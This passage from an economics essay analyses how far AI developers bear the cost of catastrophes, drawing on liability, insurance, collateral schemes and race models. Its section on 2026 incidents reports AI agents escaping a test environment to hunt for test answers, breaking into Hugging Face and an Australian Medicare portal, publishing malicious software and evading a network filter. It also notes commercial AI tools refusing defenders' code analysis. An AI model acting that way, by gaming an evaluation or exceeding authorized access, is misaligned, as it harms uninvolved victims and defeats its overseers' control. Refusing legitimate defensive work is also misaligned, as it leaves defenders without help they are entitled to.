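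Jones calls his main calculation selfish because it gives no weight to future generations. But his typical person decides as if everyone else will spend the same amount, so each person pays one share and gets the protection that everybody's money buys. A developer paying alone gets only the protection its own money buys. With the corrected baseline, a dollar of safety spending is worth about a thousandth of a cent to the firm of 10,000 people. Real firms do spend money on safety, partly because the first steps are much cheaper than the model allows, and partly for reasons unrelated to extinction. Jones says that the actions of AI companies have huge externalities, and he suggests that a tax on GPUs, the chips used to train AI systems, could fund safety research.

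### What a state would pay for its own citizens

Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures against engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They expect it to cut at least 0.1 percentage points from the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people. Per dollar, this is about twenty times the reduction in Jones's baseline.

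They count only American lives. The world has fewer than nine billion people, so a catastrophe of that size would kill at least five in every nine, and the package would save an expected 181,500 Americans. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, this is worth $1.27 trillion. They assume the government pays everything at the start and the benefit arrives only after ten years. At a discount rate of 7% a year, the benefit is still worth $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive. On assumptions they find more reasonable, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

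The weakest part of the argument is the 0.1-point reduction in risk, which they do not derive from data. They ask readers to imagine many worlds that fit the present evidence, and they judge that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. Most of the money would also go to defences against pandemics, with at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. But on their cautious figures for the value of life and the discount rate, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of such a catastrophe by only about 1 in 65,000.

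A state that built frontier AI alone and counted all its citizens' lives would therefore have a strong reason to pay for safety. With 330 million citizens, it would count 33,000 times as many deaths as the firm of 10,000, but it would still leave out 96% of the world's population. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion measure that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. By their cautious estimates, it is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that share the cost. So a consortium of states would fund more safety work than any one of its members would alone.

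A government has this advantage over a firm only if its leaders weigh their citizens' lives. A president who thinks only of their own survival is in the same position as the executive in the example, except that the money comes from taxpayers. American agencies already use the value of a statistical life to judge road safety and pollution rules, so officials would not need a new method. The politics are less favourable because, as Leigh observes, nothing dramatic happens when prevention works, and a government finds it hard to take credit for that.

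### Whether a higher risk weakens the incentive

One might expect people to spend more on preventing extinction as it becomes more likely. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that the opposite can happen, because people who expect to die sooner care less about the future. In their model, each person has a yearly chance m of dying alone and M of dying in an extinction. A selfish person values wellbeing one year from now at

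(1 − M)(1 − m)

times its value today. With m at 2% and no extinction risk, wellbeing thirty years away keeps 55% of its value. If M is 1%, it keeps 40%.

Someone who cares equally about their descendants need not discount future wellbeing for the risk of their own death, because in a stable population a child replaces each person who dies. They must still discount it for the risk of extinction, which would kill the children too. A 1% yearly risk of extinction lowers the value of wellbeing thirty years from now to 74% of its full value. Growiec and Prettner conclude that a greater danger of extinction makes people less willing to invest in preventing it, unless they believe that a particular measure will lower the risk.

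A developer's safety work is such a measure if it succeeds. The table below is for a selfish person who would live another 40 years on average if there were no risk of extinction. Its last three columns give the years of life gained from a lasting reduction in that risk.

| Yearly extinction risk | Expected years left | Gain from cutting the risk by 0.5 points | Gain from halving it | Gain from removing it |
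|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28.6 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 11.4 |
| 5% | 13.3 | 1.0 | 6.7 | 26.7 |
| 10% | 8.0 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 32.0 |

The paradox holds for a cut of fixed size. Someone who faces a 10% risk every year gains little from reducing it to 9.5%, because they will probably die soon anyway. It doesn't hold when the developer can remove the danger entirely, since that is worth more the greater the danger is. Halving the risk is worth most when the yearly risk is about 3.5%.

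If all the danger comes at launch, impatience hardly matters. Lowering this one-time risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.1% of V + D, whether the risk starts at 1% or 20%. If safety work instead removes a given fraction of the risk, it is worth more when the starting risk is higher.

A sole developer is well placed to escape the paradox, since the danger comes from its own system and it can choose not to launch. Impatience could still discourage slow research. If nuclear war and other dangers carried a 3% yearly risk of extinction, humanity would have a 74% chance of surviving to see the results of a ten-year safety programme. The paradox also applies to a developer that believes in the danger, doubts that its own safety work will help and expects someone to launch eventually. It would expect a short future however much it spent on safety, and might prefer to enjoy the money now.

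## How much of a partial catastrophe the developer bears

Extinction would kill a developer's members along with everyone else. A partial catastrophe may harm them badly, slightly or not at all, and some kinds would leave them better off. Their caution about partial catastrophes therefore depends on details that don't matter in an extinction, such as where the victims live and whether the business survives.

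### The share of the harm and the fate of the prize

Let H be the total harm and s the share borne, so that the developer's own loss, D, is sH. Suppose a firm expects to gain $10 billion from its AI, and a catastrophe would do $90 billion of harm. If the catastrophe also destroys the firm's prize, the accepted risk follows the same rule as for extinction:

p* = V / (V + sH)

If the prize survives, the firm collects its $10 billion whatever happens, so the accepted risk is

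p* = V / (sH)

with a cap at 100%. A firm that bears 5% of the harm stands to lose $4.5 billion. It accepts a 69% risk if the catastrophe would destroy its prize. If the prize would survive, it goes ahead even when the catastrophe is certain.

| Share borne | Firm's own loss | Accepted risk if the prize is destroyed | Accepted risk if the prize survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $90 billion | 10% | 11% |
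| 50% | $45 billion | 18% | 22% |
| 20% | $18 billion | 36% | 56% |
| 5% | $4.5 billion | 69% | 100% |
| 1% | $0.9 billion | 92% | 100% |

In this example, whether the firm keeps its prize matters more than its share of the harm. Losing the prize affects the firm as much as another $10 billion of harm to itself, so a firm that keeps its prize would have to bear 16% of the harm to be as cautious as one that loses its prize and bears 5%.

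The same is true of spending on safety. Lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth $145 million to the firm if the catastrophe would destroy its prize, but only $45 million if the prize would survive. If all the victims are strangers and the firm bears none of the harm, those figures become $100 million and zero. So a firm with no concern for outsiders may still protect them if hurting them would ruin its business.

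A catastrophe could also destroy part of the prize. If the firm would lose half the prize and bear 5% of the harm, its total loss would be $9.5 billion. That is less than the $10 billion it gains, so it would go ahead even if the catastrophe were certain. A firm that has already paid its profits out to shareholders also has less left to lose when the harm appears.

### What a developer can lose

If a disaster kills at random, the developer's share of the deaths is the same as in an extinction. For a firm of 10,000 people, that share is about 1 in 800,000, whether the disaster kills everyone or 1% of people. But each member's chance of dying in the disaster falls from 100% to 1%. The person in the earlier example, who gained 10 from success and counted death as a loss of 90, now expects to lose only 0.9 if the disaster happens. The highest risk of disaster they would accept rises from 10%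 to 92%, even if they would also lose the gain from success. Few disasters kill at random, and well-paid people with warning and somewhere to go usually fare better than most.

The threat of lost sales restrains a developer more when the victims are its own customers. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, distinguishes accidents that hurt a product's buyers from those that hurt other people. A chatbot that invents facts is harder to sell, so its developer has a commercial reason to fix it, but preventing a rare disaster that would hurt strangers wins few sales. Investors may sell their shares after such a disaster, but mainly because they expect lawsuits, new rules or lost customers, so counting the fall in market value as a separate loss would largely count those losses twice.

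Regulators can fine a developer or stop it from operating. The fines may be tiny compared with the harm. California's SB 53, for example, sets its damage threshold at $1 billion but caps fines at $1 million per violation. A shutdown order is far more serious because it takes away the prize. For the firm in the table, losing the prize lowers the accepted risk from 100% to 69%.

Retaliation matters most when the developer is a state. Foreign courts can seldom make a government pay damages, so the injured country must rely on sanctions, sabotage or force. The developer's losses then depend on the victim's strength. A state that would hesitate to risk harming a nuclear power might be much more careless with a poor country that can't retaliate.

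### Four catastrophes compared

A pandemic would harm the developer directly to some extent, because its staff can fall ill like anyone else. But its business might survive, since demand for online services grew during Covid-19 while shops and airlines closed. Victims would also find it hard to win damages if a terrorist had used the AI to design the virus, because the developer could blame the terrorist.

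A cyberattack on a foreign country's power grid could leave the developer's buildings, staff and main customers untouched. Almost all of the developer's losses would then be ones that a court or government chose to impose.

How much an economic collapse hurts the developer depends on the cause. If an AI system sets off a financial crash, the developer may lose its investors and customers, and therefore the prize. If employers cause mass unemployment by replacing their workers with AI, the harm comes from the developer's own sales. The developer would eventually suffer if impoverished households stopped buying from its customers, but until then it would gain more as the damage grew.

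Seizing power is different because the developer gains from the outsiders' loss, so its share of the harm is negative. Suppose success with the AI alone is worth 10 and control of the country another 20. The project is worth 10 if a seizure is impossible and 30 if it is certain to succeed, so the developer wants this catastrophe to be more likely and would pay to make it so. The danger of failure restrains it. If a failed attempt would leave the leaders 90 worse off than not trying, because they would die or go to prison for life, they need at least an 82% chance of success before trying. The main protection for outsiders is therefore their ability to resist.

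### Damages that a firm cannot pay

Courts could in principle correct most of this by making the developer pay for all the harm it causes. Its share would then be 100%, wherever the victims lived, but a firm can't pay more than it has.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed how limited assets affect incentives. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm will treat the accident as costing $30,000, because that is all a court can take. Shavell also gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that might build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Its limited assets make it too willing to build the plant and, once it has, too reluctant to spend money on safety.

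In a later paper, Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, wrote the injurer's expected cost as

x + p(x) × min(y, H)

where x is the cost of its precautions, p(x) the remaining chance of an accident and y its assets. Society's cost is x + p(x)H. Once H exceeds y, further harm makes no difference to the injurer.

The legal standard can reduce the problem. Under strict liability, an injurer pays whenever it causes harm, while under negligence it pays only if it took too little care. Suppose a firm with $100 billion in assets could cause $1 trillion of harm, and a $1.5 billion precaution would cut the chance from 2% to 1%. The precaution would save society an expected $10 billion. Under strict liability, it would lower the firm's expected damages from $2 billion to only $1 billion, so the firm would skip it. Under negligence, a firm that takes the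 precaution owes nothing, so it would spend the $1.5 billion to avoid $2 billion in expected damages. This works only if a court can determine what proper care would have been, which is difficult for a technology that its own makers don't fully understand.

Liability also affects whether the firm keeps the prize. Shavell notes that if an injurer's gain is money, a court may be able to take that too. When the harm is greater than the firm's assets and prize combined, the firm loses both, and it accepts a risk of up to V/(V + y). With a prize of $10 billion and other assets of $10 billion, that is 50%, whether the harm is $90 billion or $9 trillion. A new firm with no other assets would accept any risk, because it could lose only the prize.

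Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that if an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt its developer, which would then have no financial reason to care whether even more people died. At $10 million per life, a million deaths come to $10 trillion. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. A developer that could pay $100 billion would cover 0.6% of a $16 trillion loss.

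The problem is less severe for smaller disasters. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, asked whether the leading developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. He judged from their finances in mid-2025 that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, and that many start-ups could not. He was unsure about OpenAI, which investors had valued at $300 billion that March. According to Reuters, by September 2026 OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so a $20 billion bill now looks much less likely to ruin it.

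Trout concludes, to his own surprise, that a lack of assets does less to make AI companies careless than the race for market share, overconfident founders and rivals' ability to copy safety research. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. A sole developer has no rivals to race or to copy its work, so the limit on what it can pay makes up a larger share of its remaining reasons to take too little care.

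A firm's owners and executives can also lose less than the firm does. Shareholders normally lose only what they invested, and a bankrupt company's executives usually keep their own savings. Shavell suggests making owners liable beyond their investment, or using criminal penalties. The threat of prison might deter a chief executive from recklessness even if the company had no money left, but prosecutors would have to prove a crime.

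### Punitive damages for smaller accidents

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes that no firm could pay for. He wants courts to make developers pay for that risk before a catastrophe happens, by awarding punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's actual loss) in smaller cases where the same kind of failure could have caused far more harm. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is for developers to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause.

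Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance of causing an accident that costs $1 billion, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $1 billion, but the developer would pay almost none of it. A court could correct this by adding $100 billion to the damages for the smaller accident. A 1% chance of paying that amount has an expected cost of $1 billion, which equals the catastrophe's expected harm.

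The developer would still have to be able to pay $101 billion, so the proposal reduces Shavell's problem but doesn't remove it. American constitutional law is another obstacle, because punitive damages in the example are a hundred times the compensation, and the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that a ratio much above nine would rarely be acceptable.

Weil's scheme also depends on the smaller accidents happening. He acknowledges in LawAI that it works poorly for dangers that give no warning. In a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he also conceded that a developer might respond by preventing the small accidents that lead to lawsuits while leaving the larger danger in place. To address this, he would set punitive damages highest where the measures that prevent an accident would also do most to prevent the catastrophe. Judges would need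 good technical evidence to identify those accidents.

### Insurance

A firm that can't pay for a disaster has little reason to insure against it. If Shavell's injurer with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. A government can solve this by making insurance compulsory, so that the insurer charges the firm in advance for harm it couldn't pay for afterwards.

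Shavell's later paper gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, they expect to pay $1,000 in damages. A policy that covers $500,000 costs $5,000, so they bear more of the expected harm. If the insurer can see what precautions they take, reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves them $500 in premiums, compared with $100 in expected damages without the policy.

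If an insurer can't see a policyholder's precautions, insurance can increase the risk of harm, because the policyholder pays the same premium however careless they are and the insurer pays the victims. An insurer of frontier AI would therefore need to inspect the developer's systems and understand what it found.

Commercial cover is also limited in size. Trout treats $20 billion as its ceiling, which is one eight-hundredth of the estimated American cost of Covid-19. He also expects existing policies to exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. He recommends compulsory catastrophe cover from a specialized insurer, preferably one that the developers own together, since each would then have a reason to watch the others. A shared-liability proposal described on Oxford Law Blogs, which has a similar aim, would make AI companies jointly responsible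 for damage beyond what any one of them could pay. Neither kind of mutual supervision works if there is only one developer.

For still larger harms, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government act as insurer and charge developers a fee based on experts' estimates of the risk. The fee could cover even extinction, because it is meant to make developers pay for the danger in advance rather than to compensate anyone afterwards. This might work well for a private sole developer, but a government developer would be paying the fee to itself.

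Nuclear power provides a precedent for a more limited scheme. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends making AI developers solely liable for certain catastrophes, regardless of fault, with compulsory insurance and a cap on what they owe. The cap makes the risk insurable, but the developer bears none of the harm above it. According to Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, strict liability could also raise insurance costs for the people it protects so much that they would be worse off unless it made AI a good deal safer.

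### Collateral paid in advance

Tan would require a developer to hand over a large sum to an independent custodian before deploying an advanced system. The custodian would hold the money in escrow or as backing for a catastrophe bond. The developer would forfeit it by deploying the system without an independent safety certificate, even if no disaster followed. The penalty therefore doesn't depend on anyone surviving to collect it, or on the developer remaining solvent.

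In Tan's two-player race, the collateral should equal the planner's loss of 2D, which is twice each player's loss. Tan calls this the double liability rule. The collateral has to cover the whole social cost because the fear of disaster doesn't affect who deploys first in his race. A sole developer already counts its own loss, so its collateral would only need to cover the part that outsiders bear, (1 − s)H.

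The required collateral also depends on when the developer would lose it. Tan's formula counts it as lost only if the AI turns out to be unsafe, although his text says that any uncertified deployment forfeits it. If uncertified deployment always forfeits the collateral, a much smaller sum has the same effect. For the firm with a 5% share of a $90 billion harm and a 10% risk, Tan's formula, adapted to a sole developer, requires $85.5 billion. With certain forfeiture, $8.55 billion is enough, because that sum plus the firm's own expected loss of $0.45 billion equals the full $9 billion of expected harm. The firm can raise the smaller sum more easily, but the regulator needs a fair estimate of the risk to set it.

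Tan thinks the scheme works best for disasters that people survive, such as widespread economic disruption or the failure of critical infrastructure. These do a finite amount of harm, so a regulator has a sum to aim for. No one could post enough collateral to cover extinction. At $10 million per life, a 1% risk to everyone alive comes to $800 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year. Tan adds that a smaller sum would still discourage some unsafe deployments, and would help against extinction too if the same fault could cause either kind of disaster.

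A developer that expects to dominate the world might be willing to accept even a very large forfeit. The scheme also needs an independent body to issue the certificate, and a government that built the AI might be reluctant to create such a body.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, several AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into other organizations' computers. The harm was far below any definition of catastrophe, but these cases show what developers lose when their systems hurt outsiders.

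The best-known victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and got into Hugging Face's systems, looking for answers to the test (Monroy, 2026, *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*). Hugging Face had to investigate and contain the attack. Commercial AI tools refused to analyse the attackers' code, so the company used an open Chinese model to review more than 17,000 actions (Jacobs, 2026, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*).

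Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for full records of the agents' activity and $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either when Jacobs wrote. The $100 million is about 1/14,000 of the valuation OpenAI was seeking two months later. Delangue told CNN that his company, with about 200 staff, had neither the resources nor the desire for a long court case, according to *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), a Russian account of the interview. Shavell's problem did not arise, because OpenAI could easily have paid for the damage. But a developer can also avoid paying if its victim chooses not to sue.

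A public interest law group did sue OpenAI, Lotz (2026) reported on 29 September in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, the suit seeks an order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

OpenAI's agents also entered an online portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Any harm from such an intrusion would fall on Australian patients and taxpayers, who had no part in OpenAI's decisions. Using Medicare gives them no contract with OpenAI that they could cancel.

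After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own records. According to Anadolu Agency, the company announced on 30 July that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests since April. One model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The three organizations and the owners of those systems bore the direct harm, while Anthropic's most visible loss was time. The company wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

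OpenAI lost time as well. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused one kind of training for two weeks. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its largest planned training run had stayed on hold until 28 August. A wider pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India traced it to an agent that got round a network filter during training, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites. Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

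These delays are evidence against the simplest version of the argument, in which a developer ignores any harm it doesn't bear. Both companies gave up time in a competitive market after incidents that had mainly hurt other people. They may have cared about the victims, but they also had selfish reasons to stop. Customers don't want agents that ignore instructions, governments were paying attention, and a system that breaks into a stranger's network could do the same to its maker's. All these reasons were strong because the incidents became public, and would be weaker for a secret state project whose victims never learned who had harmed them.

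### The CrowdStrike outage

A larger accident, which involved no AI agents, gives a rough measure of how much of the loss a developer bears. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, an insurance analytics firm, estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly.

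CrowdStrike's shares fell by more than a third within about two weeks, reducing its market value by roughly $30 billion. For a short time, its owners' paper losses were several times as large as those customers' losses. But most customers stayed, and by early 2025 the shares had passed their old price. In the two quarters after the outage, the company reported about $55 million in related costs and estimated that concessions to customers had reduced its revenue by about $60 million. Together, these amounts equal around 2% of the customers' loss.

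The courts could still raise this share. Delta Air Lines, which cancelled about 7,000 flights, says it lost $500 million. In 2025 a judge in Georgia allowed most of its lawsuit against CrowdStrike to continue. If Delta recovered the whole sum, CrowdStrike's share would rise to about 11%. CrowdStrike's lawyers argue that its contract with Delta limits any damages to a few million dollars.

The victims of an AI catastrophe might have no contract with the developer, so such a clause would not bind them. But American courts usually refuse to compensate strangers for purely financial losses, and strangers cannot punish a company by taking their business elsewhere. CrowdStrike bore only a small part of the cost in the first months, even though it had paying customers and strong competitors and nobody disputed that its update had caused the crash.

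## How race models treat shared and unshared disasters

A developer with rivals has to consider what happens if it holds back and someone else doesn't. Economists and political scientists study this problem with race models, in which players can trade safety for a better chance of finishing first. In some models a disaster harms every player, as extinction would, while in others it harms only the player who caused it, as a dangerous product can ruin the company that sold it.

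In race models, players are usually less careful when a disaster would harm everyone than when it would harm only the player that causes it, even though that player suffers either way. A player that loses to a careless rival is safe from a private disaster but not from a shared one, so it has less reason to step aside. How much this matters depends on whether a player can reduce the danger by holding back.

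### Teams that choose how careful to be

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and m, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If m is large, capability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by lowering s.

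A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e measures enmity and ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/m. Winning is worth s to the team, while losing is worth s(1 − e), because the rival's AI is just as likely to fail. The difference is se, so cutting the corner brings an expected gain of εse/m. The cost arises when the team would have won anyway, which happens 1/n of the time. Its AI is then more likely to cause a disaster by ε, for an expected loss of ε/n. In equilibrium, where no team can gain by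 changing its choice, the two amounts are equal, which gives

s = m / (en)

or full safety if m is at least en. With two teams and e = m = 1, each chooses a safety level of one half, so the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams' enmity falls to 0.5, they choose full safety and the risk disappears.

The size of the disaster affects the result, even though the payoffs always set success at 1 and disaster at 0. Suppose the earlier developer, with a gain (V) of 10 and an own loss (D) of 90, gets nothing if a rival succeeds. Its success and disaster payoffs are then 100 apart, and a rival's success leaves it 10 worse off than its own, so e is 0.1. If m is also 0.1, two such developers run a 50% risk. If D rises to 190, the greater loss lowers e to 0.05, and both choose full safety. The 50% risk at m = 1 arises only if teams consider a rival's victory as bad as extinction.

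Armstrong and colleagues analysed only shared disasters, but their model is easy to adapt to unshared ones. If a disaster harms only the team that caused it, and a losing team gets 1 − e whatever happens to the winner, the value of winning instead of losing becomes s − (1 − e). The equilibrium safety level then becomes m/n + 1 − e. The table compares the two versions for two teams with m = 0.5.

| Enmity (e) | Risk if a disaster harms both teams | Risk if it harms only the team that caused it |
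|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.75 | 67% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 0% |

At middling levels of enmity, teams are more careful when a disaster would harm only the team that causes it. A team that loses the race is then safe, so it has less reason to fight for first place. When enmity (e) is 1, it makes no difference whether the disaster is shared, because a losing team already gets the lowest possible payoff.

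### Disasters that hit only the careless developer

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) starts with the private case, in which a careless developer bears the loss itself. Two developers race through many rounds of work towards a large prize and earn a small income along the way. A careful developer pays a safety cost each round. A careless one pays nothing and works k times as fast, but has a probability p of losing everything it has earned. Developers copy whichever strategy is earning more, rather than working out the best one in advance.

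In a short race, the prize matters far more than the income. Two careful developers each expect half of it. Two careless ones also expect half and get it k times sooner, but they keep it only with probability 1 − p. The careful pair does better if

p > 1 − 1/k.

However, a careless developer paired with a careful one takes the whole prize. This helps carelessness spread, and careful strategies prevail only if

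p > 1 − 1/(3k).

If careless developers are 1.5 times as fast as careful ones, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between these thresholds, developers would all be better off if everyone were careful, but they end up careless. With five developers in each race, the upper threshold rises to 94%, because a larger group is more likely to include a careless developer who wins.

In an appendix, Han and colleagues assume the disaster also wipes out a careful rival's earnings. This leaves both thresholds for short races unchanged, because a careful developer that has lost the prize to a careless one has almost no earnings for the disaster to destroy.

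In a long race, where income matters more than the prize, a careful developer has something to lose. One strategy in the model is to start carefully and then copy the rival's last move. With the paper's example values and no monitoring, this strategy prevails over carelessness if the risk of disaster is above 25%. The threshold rises to 50% if a disaster also takes everything from the careful rival, because being careful then doesn't protect a developer from someone else's carelessness.

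Han and colleagues see this as an improvement because, in this example, developers earn more on average by being careless whenever the risk is below 50%. But their measure of social welfare counts only the developers' payoffs. If a disaster also harmed outsiders, carelessness would be best for society over a smaller range of risks. The model also fits bankruptcy better than extinction, since nobody in it can lose more than they have earned.

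### How a shared loss can cancel out

Rohin Shah expected the United States and China to take fewer risks in an AI race because a disaster would destroy both countries. Tan also assumes that a disaster would destroy both, but concludes that this would not deter them.

In Tan's race, whoever deploys AGI first is the leader and the other player is the follower. The leader pays a development cost I. With probability p the AI is unsafe, and each player loses D. Otherwise the AI is worth V, of which the follower gets a share f. The expected payoffs are:

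Leader: (1 − f)(1 − p)V − pD − I

Follower: f(1 − p)V − pD

A player deploys when leading is at least as good as following. The term −pD appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out of the comparison, and the condition becomes

V ≥ I / ((1 − 2f)(1 − p)).

This threshold doesn't contain D, so the players deploy at the same point however bad the disaster would be. Tan calls this the cancellation effect and contrasts it with a nuclear stand-off, where a state that holds back from a first strike keeps the peace. That state compares the expected loss from war with no loss, so a more destructive war deters it more.

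A player deciding only whether deployment is better than nothing happening would require the leader's payoff to be positive:

V ≥ (I + pD) / ((1 − f)(1 − p)).

Tan calls the region between the two thresholds the suicide region. Players there deploy even though they expect to lose by deploying, because they expect to lose more if their rival deploys first.

Suppose the winner takes the whole prize, V = 10, development costs 1, and there is a 20% chance of a disaster that costs each developer D = 90. The leader's expected payoff is −11 and the follower's is −18, so each wants to lead, although both would get 0 if nobody deployed. If D is 900, the payoffs are −173 and −180, so leading is still better by 7.

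The suicide region covers every V between 1.25 and 23.75 when D is 90, and its upper end rises to 226 when D is 900. Tan's formula for the width has the wrong sign, but Tan correctly concludes that the region grows with D. As it grows, players expect to lose from more of the deployments they would make anyway. A worse disaster doesn't make anyone deploy sooner, because the lower threshold stays at 1.25.

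Tan suggests closing the region by sharing the prize, for instance through a treaty that obliges the winner to pass on part of the profits. The follower's share would have to be at least

f = pD / (I + 2pD)

which is 49% in this example. With nearly half the prize guaranteed, a player gains little by going first. The difficulty is that Tan expects the winner to dominate its rival militarily as well as economically. A state that feared this would have little reason to trust a promise that it could not enforce after losing.

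### Launching first to stop a less careful rival

The losses cancel only if both players would run the same risk. Suppose a player believes that its own AI has a 20% chance of causing a disaster and its rival's has a 30% chance. With D at 90, leading is still worth −11, but following is now worth −27, so the advantage of leading rises from 7 to 16. The extra 9, which Tan calls the saviour premium, is D multiplied by the difference between the two risks.

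Here a worse disaster does make players hurry. If D is 900, the premium is 90. Even if D is 90, the player would launch an AI of no economic value just to keep its rival from launching a more dangerous one. Tan gives Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman as examples of leaders who have justified joining or speeding up the race by saying they would be safer than their rivals. At most one of them can be the safest, but each has a reason to hurry as long as he believes he is.

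A state in a race has a reason to take risks to stop a reckless rival, because the rival's disaster would harm it too. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, examines this in a model of two states racing to deploy a risky technology. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, losing the race lowers it by e, which is less than 1, and winning doesn't lower it. In one extension, a disaster harms mainly the state that deployed the technology, so stopping a reckless rival is no longer a reason for the other state to take risks.

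Suppose a state can either deploy now at a 10% risk of disaster or let its rival deploy at a 30% risk. Losing the race would harm it only slightly (e = 0.1, where a disaster counts as 1). Deploying carries an expected harm of 0.1. If a disaster would harm both states, holding back carries an expected harm of 0.37, with 0.3 from the risk of disaster and 0.07 from the chance that the rival wins safely, so the state deploys. If the rival's disaster would harm only the rival, holding back carries an expected harm of just 0.07, so the state waits.

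A state may still cut corners to win the race even when a disaster would harm only the state that caused it. Stafford and colleagues find that their two main results hold whether disasters are shared or unshared. One is that the race can be more dangerous when one state is somewhat behind than when the two are level. A trailing state that badly wants to win and has a fair chance may gamble on technology it doesn't yet understand. Once it has caught up, it can get the same performance at a lower risk.

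The other result is that safety research can backfire. In an example with e at 0.3, both states deploy the most powerful version they have if each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Above about 20%, they can settle on a more cautious course, in which neither deploys while one is ahead and both deploy a less powerful version if they draw level. Research that lowers the risk per attempt from 21% to 16% could therefore make an eventual disaster more likely. But if the states would deploy their most powerful version anyway, any improvement in its safety helps.

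### When holding back lowers the risk

Tan assumes that the chance of disaster is the same whether a player leads or follows. But safety research lowers this chance over time in the model, so a player that could delay the first launch by holding back would reduce the danger. Suppose it could delay the launch by a year, during which the risk falls from 20% to 18%. With D at 90, leading now is worth −11 and following a year later is worth −16.2, so the player prefers to lead. With D at 900, leading now is worth −173 and following a year later is worth −162, so it prefers to wait, even though its rival will take the whole prize. In this example, waiting is better whenever D is above 350.

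In a 2025 report for RAND, an American research organization, Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon studied how states decide whether to race at all. As Tan describes their model, two states start in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to both racing. If the harm from the shared risk exceeds the advantage of being first, the dilemma becomes a coordination game. Each state then does best to hold back if the other does, but racing may still be its best response if the other races.

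The payoffs below are illustrative and do not come from RAND. Two states share a prize of 10 if both are careful. If only one races, it takes the whole prize, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning it. The risk of disaster is 20% if one or both race and zero if neither does. A disaster destroys the prize and reduces each state's payoff by D.

| What the two states do | Payoff to one state if D = 10 | Payoff to one state if D = 90 |
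|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 5 | 5 |
| Only this state races | 6 | −10 |
| Both race | 2 | −14 |
| Only the other state races | −2 | −18 |

With D at 10, racing is the better choice whatever the other state does. With D at 90, racing against a careful rival turns a gain of 5 into a loss of 10, so mutual restraint is stable. If the rival races, racing too is better by 4 in both columns. This is Tan's cancellation effect, which in this game applies only if the rival races anyway.

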